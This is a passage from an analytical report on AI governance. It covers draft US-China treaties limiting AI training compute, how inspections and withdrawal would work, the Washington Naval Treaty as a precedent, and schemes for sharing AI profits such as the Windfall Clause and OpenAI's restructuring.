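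It could help if members stood to lose more by leaving. A member that left Intelsat after 1973 was due repayment for its share, and the satellites stayed with the organization. But a country that left an AI project could keep copies of the models and any chips on its territory. To keep the leader in, the other members would have to ensure that it lost more than 10 by leaving, perhaps by spreading the project's computers across several countries and agreeing to cut off chip supplies to any member that left.

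The allies might have the power to do this at first. The United States depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan for advanced chips, whereas its satellite technology was clearly ahead of all its partners'. But Hadshar warns that this dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips. The allies would need to negotiate the exit terms before then, and to act faster than Intelsat's members, who took four years from the opening of the conference to put the new terms into effect.

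## Draft treaties between leading and trailing AI states

No government has signed a treaty that limits how powerful AI systems may become, but researchers have drafted and analyzed several. Most would need both the United States, which has the best models, and China, which is some months behind, to take part. Intelsat asked its strongest member to accept a smaller share of the votes as its lead shrank. By contrast, a treaty to halt AI development would require the leader to stop advancing, perhaps while its lead was still growing, and the trailing state to stop while it was behind.

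### What the proposals would limit

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text and defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

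The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would also have to keep a cluster in a declared and monitored data centre if it was more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

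The draft would also ban some research, because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the computation limit would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council that governs the treaty, and each would have a veto. The council could also amend the treaty by consensus without asking the treaty's other members, so a smaller state could be bound by rules it had never accepted.

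*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that would allow frontier development to continue under supervision. Each state would regulate the largest training runs on its territory. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export the most advanced chips only to states that met those standards. The United States, its allies and private companies could also train frontier models in a joint project.

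States that join get access to chips, which is a strong incentive because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot simply stockpile them and leave. Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of general rivalry, China's objections to American chip controls and allied fears of espionage.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the NATO members have signed a treaty with a limit on training computation like MIRI's, and asks how the limit should end. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

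| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main members | US and China, then as many states as possible | US and its allies, probably without China | China and the NATO members |
| Main limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Safety rules for the largest training runs | A cap on training computation |
| Main reason to comply | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Access to advanced chips | Reputation |
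| How the limits could loosen | The council agrees that development is safe | Standards change as evidence accumulates | Members agree on conditions within five years |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would end the United States' technological lead, impose losses on industry and risk exposing sensitive information. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States and would have to let American inspectors into its data centres. Under Belfield's plan, the United States would give up much less, since it could keep developing AI, while chip importers would have to accept standards written mostly by others.

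### Whether the leading state would join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a simple condition for when a state would rather have an agreement than race. The agreement is worth 1 to the state. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it and a catastrophe are both worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the state's chance of winning otherwise, racing is worth

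*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p*,

and the state joins if this is less than 1.

Suppose the leading state has an 80 percent chance of winning, the trailing state has a 20 percent chance, and both value victory at 2.

| Risk of catastrophe | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the trailing state | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.32 | Stays out |
| 30% | 1.12 | 0.28 | Stays out |
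| 37.5% | 1.00 | 0.25 | Indifferent |
| 40% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Joins |

The leader therefore needs to believe that a race is very dangerous before it joins, but the risk required depends heavily on how much it values winning. If it values victory at 1.5, it joins at any risk above about 17 percent. At 3, the risk has to exceed 58 percent. Aarne and Petrie consider values up to 1.5 and risks of at least 10 percent reasonable. At a value of 1.5 and a risk of 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to this leader, so it would narrowly stay out of the treaty.

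The paper also gives a level of risk above which no state should race, however good its chances of winning. Its formula implies that this level is 1 − 1/*U*, where *U* is the value of victory, or one third when *U* is 1.5. The paper prints the level as 1/*U*, which is correct only when *U* is 2.

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe may understate the appeal of racing. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the leader's payoff at a 40 percent risk would rise from 0.96 to 0.996, and it would only narrowly choose to join the treaty. A government that expected to be comfortable in second place would need more persuading.

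### What the trailing state can offer

Aarne and Petrie note that the trailing state could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader. At a 30 percent risk, the leader needs at least 1.12 from an agreement. The trailing state would get 1 from an equal agreement and only 0.28 from a race, so it could give up 0.12 and still be much better off than in a race.

If concessions move value from one state to the other without loss, any agreement that gives the leader between 1.12 and 1.72 is better for both than racing. With equal bargaining weights, the leader would get 1.42 and the trailing state 0.58. When victory is worth 2, the two states' payoffs from racing add up to 2(1 − *d*), where *d* is the risk of catastrophe, while an agreement is worth 2 in total. Both can therefore gain from a deal whenever *d* is above zero. If victory is worth 3, both can gain only when the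 risk exceeds a third.

Real concessions are worth less when the trailing state can stop delivering them later. China could promise steady shipments of rare earths, which it restricted in 2025, or accept a smaller quota of chips. But it would deliver the rare earths over many years, while the United States would give up the best use of its lead in the first few years. If China later stopped delivering, the lead might already be gone. Up-front payments would reduce this commitment problem.

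A trailing state can also make racing worse for the leader. Belfield writes that a rival unable to win might try sanctions, sabotage or even threats of military strikes. Such threats could persuade the leader to negotiate, but they would also raise the risk of a war that both want to avoid.

The two sides would probably want different promises. Aarne and Petrie expect a trailing state to ask for a balance-of-power guarantee, under which the leader limits its lead, for example by capping its computing power or sharing its best models. The leader would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which would let it keep advancing if it promised not to build anything that threatens other states' security, such as missile defenses that make their nuclear weapons useless. If the leader later invented a threat nobody had foreseen, the trailing state would have to renegotiate from a much weaker position.

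### How states would check each other

Under MIRI's draft, states would have 120 days to find and register their chip clusters, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. The hard part is finding clusters that a government hides. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

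By their estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. If training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need 12 days, and one of 10,000 a little over a day. A cluster that satellites might miss could therefore break the limit before anyone noticed. The larger cluster would need about four months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶, so spies and whistleblowers would have more time to uncover the most dangerous projects. The draft would offer whistleblowers asylum.

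*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, acknowledges that even the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and warns that inspections may be blocked over sovereignty before they reach their technical limits.

MIRI's draft has a similar weakness, because the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. A state that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours, but the executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to detect cheating when inspections are blocked.

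Aarne and Petrie hope to make inspections less intrusive by building the checks into the chips. A separate processor on each device would report what kind of work the chip was doing, or refuse to run forbidden work, without revealing the data. Two rival blocs could each supply one such processor, and the chip would run only if both agreed. Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

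Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the trailing state starts six months behind. At first, that state would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But both states keep installing chips during the pause, so after two years, catching up in secret would take less than six months.

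A shorter response time calls for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for voluntary cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause.

Gan's dates depend on invented values, but any treaty that stops training without slowing the growth of computing power becomes harder to enforce every month. MIRI's draft would track new chips but let factories keep making them. A cap on each side's total computing power, which Aarne and Petrie mention as an option, would make the treaty last longer.

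### Leaving the treaty

Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member judges this for itself, so the notice period usually protects the others more than the stated grounds do. Notice periods vary widely across the past treaties in Finke's survey and the two proposals.

| Treaty | Notice | How members have used it |
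|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| New START (nuclear arms) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation instead |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Nobody has left |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | – |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | – |

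Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a state outside the treaty started building one, members could leave before the data centre was finished. But if a member that already had large data centres running left, the remaining members would have only four months to prepare.

MIRI's draft treaty requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during the notice period, but the state would keep what its researchers learned while it was a member. The remaining members could still use sanctions, sabotage or force against it after it left if it worked on superintelligence. These terms are credible against a small state. If the United States or China left to race toward superintelligence, it would have little reason to surrender its chips, and forcing it to do so could mean war.

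Technical measures would be harder to ignore. Scher and colleagues mention giving each side switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Under Belfield's proposal, members would stop supplying new chips to a state that left. This would hurt the state more each year, but it would still have working hardware at first.

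Easy exit can still lead more states to join a treaty. Suppose a state values membership at 1 but sees a 20 percent chance that the treaty will turn against it, in which case staying would be worth 0.2 and leaving 0.7. Membership is worth 0.84 on average if the state cannot leave and 0.94 if it can. If never joining is worth 0.9, the state joins only if the treaty has an exit clause.

Suppose the treaty is worth 1 to the other members while this state belongs and 0.3 when it does not. With the exit clause, their expected value is 0.86, far better than the 0.3 they would get if the state never joined. Their worst outcome is still 0.3. The treaty makes that outcome less likely, and a long notice period only postpones it. If the state would have joined without the clause, including it lowers the others' expected value by 0.14 without benefiting them.

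### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922, five naval powers agreed to unequal limits on their largest warships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the powers scrapped dozens of ships.

Japan wanted seven-tenths of the American limit but got three-fifths. American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' telegrams and learned that it would settle for less, so the American negotiators could hold out. Japan also knew that American shipyards could outbuild its own by much more than five to three. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their western Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

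The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to run until the end of 1936, and after that until two years after any member gave notice. A member could leave without giving a reason, and a single notice would end the treaty for everyone. The limits on battleships largely held for more than a decade, but the powers moved much of their competition into cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. A limit on training computation could similarly push developers towards better algorithms, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research.

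Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, the United States and Britain refused, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December. The treaty ended two years later. Japan still had its fleet and shipyards, and in November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's tonnage limit.

Two years' notice of withdrawal from a naval treaty gave the other parties some protection, because a battleship like the *Yamato* took four years to build. The same notice period would give less protection in an AI treaty, because a state that already has data centres could start a forbidden training run the day its notice expired.

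Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to omit an exit clause if no capable state remains outside. But the treaty had an exit clause, which no party could use to leave before the end of 1936, so its history better supports a long fixed term than omitting the clause. The history also suggests that a trailing power may accept a smaller share when it would lose a race, then stop accepting it when it feels stronger.

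### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that Trump and Xi Jinping established a channel for handling AI incidents at a summit in Washington in September 2026 and planned further talks for November. Scher and colleagues include hotlines of this kind among the preparations for a treaty. The summit set no limits on either country's AI development.

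In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither side explained how this would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The United States and China had already reached an understanding on control of nuclear weapons in 2024.

China rejects American calls to slow down AI development. The research group Omdia believes Beijing sees these calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of a Guardian report. China does favor other forms of cooperation. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", as quoted in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). China has also proposed a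 World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and a foreign ministry spokesperson argued that major countries should not own AI, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026).

In the simple model, the trailing state should be more eager to sign than the leading state. But China may doubt that a freeze that preserved the American lead would be as valuable as an equal agreement. It may also think that its chance of winning a race is above 20 percent, or that losing would be tolerable.

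The American position fits the model more easily. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". A leading state that expects to win and sees a modest risk of catastrophe has little reason to accept limits.

### Would either side accept inspection?

Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. The United States can regulate its own companies and has no incentive to bind them through a treaty. China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. MIRI's draft would require much of this access. A state would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP and hand over copies of the model on request.

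Supporters of a treaty cite the Cold War as a precedent. The Soviet Union long refused on-site inspections, so the first nuclear agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence that needed no permission. By the 1990s the two sides had carried out hundreds of inspections under the START treaty. Belfield adds that the IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until 13 years after it was founded. Trust can grow in stages, but there may not be decades to build it for AI. Early verification would also be weaker, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what a data centre is computing.

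Another reply is that technology can replace much of the access that states fear. A chip could prove that it is running only an old model without revealing users' questions or the model's weights. Scher and colleagues estimate that hardware secure enough for this is two to five years away, and until then their draft needs inspectors with physical access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on detecting violations could help evaders, so researchers also have to be careful about what they publish.

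The strongest reply is that governments' willingness depends on how much danger they see. Both superpowers accepted intrusive inspections when they feared nuclear war more than spying. Chatham House itself thinks lasting rules may emerge after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination. In the entry calculation, a disaster that raised the leader's estimate of the risk from 30 to 40 percent would change its decision. A draft written beforehand would then save time, provided governments could recover from the disaster.

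### Where developers fit

Developers would bear most of the restrictions in these treaties through national laws, even though they would not sign any of the treaties themselves. The United States passed such a law after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention and amended its Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep their large data centres and earn money from existing models, but not train better ones. This restriction would be a severe loss for a company with long-term obligations as large as Anthropic's. If a government took their chips, American companies could demand compensation under the Constitution. Researchers at AI companies would also face interviews by foreign officials and checks on their employment. MIRI estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for states to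 keep track of many of them.

Companies would lose less under Belfield's plan, because those that complied with safety rules could keep buying advanced chips and training new models. They could also share in the joint project's profits. Belfield thinks a government would need their willing help, since nationalizing them would be extremely expensive and legally difficult.

Developers would have no seat at the negotiations, so they would have to influence the treaty through their own governments. The American pharmaceutical industry did so in the 1990s, when it lobbied to protect its trade secrets from inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies could likewise argue that inspections might expose their model weights. Finke expects them to work hard to satisfy whatever conditions would relax the limits, whether or not doing so made AI safer.

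Some developers might welcome a treaty because it would also bind their foreign rivals, which company pledges and national laws cannot reliably do. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Finke urges companies to turn their own rules for releasing a model into conditions that a treaty could use.

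## Promises to share AI profits, made in advance

The draft treaties deal mainly with danger. If advanced AI turns out to be safe and extremely profitable, governments and developers will still have to settle how much of the money goes to people who own no part of the companies. A developer gives up little by promising a share while the profits are hypothetical, but keeping the promise in force is harder once they look likely. OpenAI's cap on investor returns, adopted in 2019 and removed in 2025, is the best test so far of whether such a promise lasts.

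### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits. It defines a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". Companies would sign before any had a serious prospect of earning that much. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, and particularly to address harm the technology had done, such as lost jobs.

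Their illustrative schedule is based only on the size of the profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Like an income tax, it applies higher rates to higher slices of profit.

| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of the slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
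| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company's profits equal 2 percent of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent. On the next 0.9 percent it owes a hundredth, or 0.009 percent of gross world product, and on the last 1 percent it owes a fifth, or 0.2 percent. The total is 0.209 percent of gross world product, or 10.45 percent of the company's profits. In a world economy of $120 trillion, the company would earn $2.4 trillion a year and give away about $251 billion.

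In that economy, payments would start at $120 billion of profit, which is more than Anthropic's annualized sales as of October 2026. The schedule can also apply to profits that have little to do with AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned roughly $130 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and would owe only about $100 million on that profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated the cost of signing for a hypothetical company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting at about 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (A rate of exactly 10 percent gives nearly $1 billion.) If the company instead had a 10 percent chance of owing that sum every year, starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $190 billion, and few boards would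 sign.

The low early cost also makes the clause easier to defend in court, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could expect when they approved it. The paper compares the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and they later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The options were reasonable when Facebook granted them, even though $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up.

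Many people would rather tax the windfall and let elected governments spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but the clause needs only the consent of individual companies rather than the political majority required for a tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, partly because taxes may not be enough if a few developers monopolize the profits.

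Evasion is a more serious problem. A company that spends its income on research and expansion can report little profit for years while its owners grow rich from a rising share price. Careful drafting would help, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably cannot stop a company that is determined to break it. No frontier developer appears to have signed such a clause.

### How OpenAI's cap worked

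OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, made a similar promise when it created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary capped each investor's total return. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Once investors had reached their caps, all further profits belonged to the nonprofit, whereas the top rate in the Windfall Clause is 50 percent.

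OpenAI removed the cap long before its profits came near the limit. In December 2024 it proposed to hand the business to a new company and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The proposal did not mention the cap, but in May 2025 OpenAI made clear that it would remove it. Investors had pressed for this, and half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring and the end of the cap.

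OpenAI's recapitalization needed approval from its nonprofit's board and from Microsoft, its longtime backer. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. The public had no vote, but under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

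Other groups could only try to persuade these officials. In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and plans.

The two attorneys general had strong bargaining power, because a lawsuit could have cost OpenAI $20 billion of investment. If the talks had failed, the profit cap would have stayed. But a profit cap helps the public only if the company earns extreme profits, and OpenAI needed a lot of capital to have a chance of earning them.

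### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025, Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta each agreed not to object, in return for largely the same commitments. They had already persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company. The clause numbers below come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

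| Clauses | What OpenAI agreed to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep both headquarters in California | The boards' legal duties come first |
| 2 | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Applies only while the foundation holds its special Class N shares, which its board may give up |
| 3–6 | The company has the same mission as the foundation and publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | The clauses set no measure of success |
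| 7 | The foundation must approve a sale of the company, a change to its mission and most new voting shares | Applies only while the foundation holds its Class N shares |
| 8–11 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and a foundation committee can halt a release | The details of the committee's authority are in a document that OpenAI has not published |
| 12 | Keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | No specific measures |
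| 13 | The foundation gets research, models and staff help without charge | Only what it reasonably requires |
| 14–16, 21 | Most company directors are independent, a second foundation director stays off the company's board, and directors on both boards get yearly training | The company's board decides who counts as independent |
| 17–18 | Yearly public reports, and regular meetings with the attorney general's office | The company writes the reports |
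| 19–20 | 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | The attorney general gets time to review the change, but no veto |

Unlike most memoranda of understanding, the one between OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta sends disputes to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object to OpenAI's restructuring depended on the company having given his office complete and accurate information. Australia got nothing comparable from Anthropic, probably because it had no power to block something the company badly wanted.

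The notice period is useful because an attorney general who learns of a harmful change three weeks ahead can ask a court to stop it. But Bonta could not block the change on his own, and the court would have to find that the foundation's directors were breaching their duties.

The agreement does not set the public's share of the profits. It relies on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit when it was made. It also does not set a minimum size for the foundation's stake or prevent new share issues from diluting it.

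### The cap and the new stake compared

In place of the cap, the foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant giving it additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at two advocacy groups, compares this with the old arrangement, in which the nonprofit reportedly held about 2 percent plus the right to all profits above the cap.

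Whether the public gained depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not disclosed the full details of the caps, so the example below assumes they totaled $3 trillion for all investors. It leaves out the warrant and any dilution.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $60 billion | $780 billion |
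| $4.05 trillion | $1.05 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old arrangement was better for the nonprofit only if OpenAI paid out more than about 1.35 times the total of the caps, whatever that total was. OpenAI can fairly argue that payouts would stay below this point in most plausible futures. The foundation also has valuable shares now. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reached in March 2026. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

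Critics can reply that the cap was meant for the outcome in the last row of the table. In that outcome, OpenAI might have more money than most governments, and the foundation would need 70 percent of the company to do as well as it would have under the cap. The warrant could supply some of the 44 percentage points the foundation lacks, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. OpenAI describes the foundation as "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. That claim also seems to depend on the warrant, since Microsoft received 27 percent, slightly more than the foundation.

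Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release, but the foundation gets extra shares only if the company grows by about 17 percent a year for 15 years. A committee member might hesitate to approve a long delay as the 15-year deadline approaches.

The other dispute is over whether the nonprofit controls the company. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts and advocates interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought there were numerous ways the company could end up making the decisions.

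Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. This would be difficult for now. If the foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. If new share issues cut the foundation's stake to 15 percent, about 78 percent of the others would be enough.

Some investors may have the opposite worry. A commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the US securities regulator to delay or set conditions on OpenAI's planned share listing until the company disclosed more about the foundation's powers. It noted that the articles of incorporation do not define the "safety and security decisions" over which the foundation has sole authority. This vagueness may help the foundation if its directors are bold, but it would also make it easier for them to avoid conflict if they are cautious.

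The lawyer for Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, criticized the attorneys general for not blocking OpenAI's restructuring and promised to keep fighting it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). A jury later ruled unanimously against Musk in his lawsuit.

The agreements gave the public an enforceable safety process, which a profit cap alone could not provide, but Not For Private Gain considers the foundation's powers weaker than the management control the nonprofit had before 2025. The public is financially better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, but probably worse off if it earns a windfall. The attorneys general gave up the cap's protection in that case without publishing an estimate of what it was worth.

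### OpenAI's offer to the US government

By mid-2026 OpenAI was discussing another way to share its gains. It could donate shares to start a public wealth fund, according to ProPakistani's *US Govt Could Own Part of OpenAI Soon* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Chief executive Sam Altman had first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in 2025.

On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger measure, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go into a fund that gave the public dividends, votes and board seats. Three days later, Trump told reporters that a partnership between AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing", as quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026).

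On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and wanted other American developers to do the same. SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated that the OpenAI stake would be worth $42.6 billion and a similar stake in Anthropic $48.25 billion. The OpenAI stake equals about $125 per American. According to Tom's Hardware, Sanders's office valued its fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay everyone $1,000 a year. At the same payout rate, the OpenAI stake would give each American about $6 a year.

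Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic had supported a related idea, capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

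OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration were still very preliminary in early July, and Axios expected that a deal would need an act of Congress (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor.

The timing made that suspicion reasonable. OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 the week before at the administration's request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI was therefore discussing a gift worth tens of billions of dollars with a government that was deciding when it could sell its newest product. But Altman had been promoting the idea for about a year, so he did not invent it to get GPT-5.6 approved.

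### A shareholder that is also the regulator

An equity stake lets the public gain as a developer grows, even while the developer reports losses and pays little tax. It is also harder to take back than a promise, because someone else owns the shares. The U.S. government owns 9.9 percent of Intel, for example, and the shares rose nearly 400 percent in under a year, though other chip stocks rose too.

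The US government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. The proposed 5 percent stake would apply to what remains and add only about four percentage points, so it would not greatly change how much the government gains from a successful AI industry. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to the proposal by saying the government should just tax the companies.

A tax also treats competing companies alike, whereas a stake in one developer gives the government a reason to favor that company. Suppose that delaying a model for a month would cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, or about $17 billion. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose roughly $850 million, 85 times the annual budget of its own testing office, but would lose nothing comparable by delaying a rival's model.

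For the federal government, $850 million is a small sum, and officials who feared a serious attack would presumably still act. Politics could matter more than the money. One option Axios described was to put the shares in Trump accounts, the children's savings accounts that the government introduced under Trump. Millions of families could then see the cost of a suspension in their own balances, but they wouldn't see any harm it prevented.

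If the government held equal stakes in every large developer, the stakes would give it no reason to favor one of them, but it would still profit when the group did well. It might be slower to help a new competitor or to restrict the group for safety reasons. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Nationalization goes far beyond a 5 percent stake, but the danger he described increases with the size of the government's holding.

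A government that owns shares in a company also has a reason to rescue it, as The Decoder pointed out. OpenAI's documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Lichtenberg called a stake in companies with losses on this scale "a bailout in a blazer". Altman has opposed government guarantees and rescues, but a future administration might favor a rescue if a collapse would wipe out part of a public fund.

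The fund's design could reduce these conflicts if an independent manager held non-voting shares in many companies and had no contact with the officials who review models. Sanders's bill would instead give the public votes and board seats. The government would then have more power over what the companies do, but its officials would be judging the safety of decisions that the public's own board members had helped to make.

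### People outside the United States

OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity, but the stakes under discussion would benefit Americans, about 4 percent of the world's population. Foreign customers also pay for OpenAI's products, and foreign workers may lose jobs to them. *Democratising AI* gives another reason to share more widely, which is that generative models draw their value from centuries of human work. Much of that work came from people outside the United States.

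The access deals that smaller states sign with developers mostly provide services and computing power rather than a share of profits. Governments can tax a developer's local sales, but a small state that taxes them heavily may lose the service. The OpenAI Foundation can spend money abroad, but the California agreement does not require it to.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider international sharing a main advantage of the Windfall Clause over most taxes. The $251 billion a year in the earlier example would be about $31 for each person in the world. If the money went only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get more than $300 a year, a large addition to an income of under $3 a day. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would choose the recipients. They want a process that is effective, accountable and legitimate and that developers would still agree to, but these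 aims could easily conflict.

The developer's home government might also object. If an American company promised hundreds of billions of dollars to people abroad, the money would come out of profits that its shareholders could otherwise claim. A government that owned 5 percent of the company would be one of those shareholders, and it would also control the company's export licences.

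## Arguments for and against fixing protections in advance

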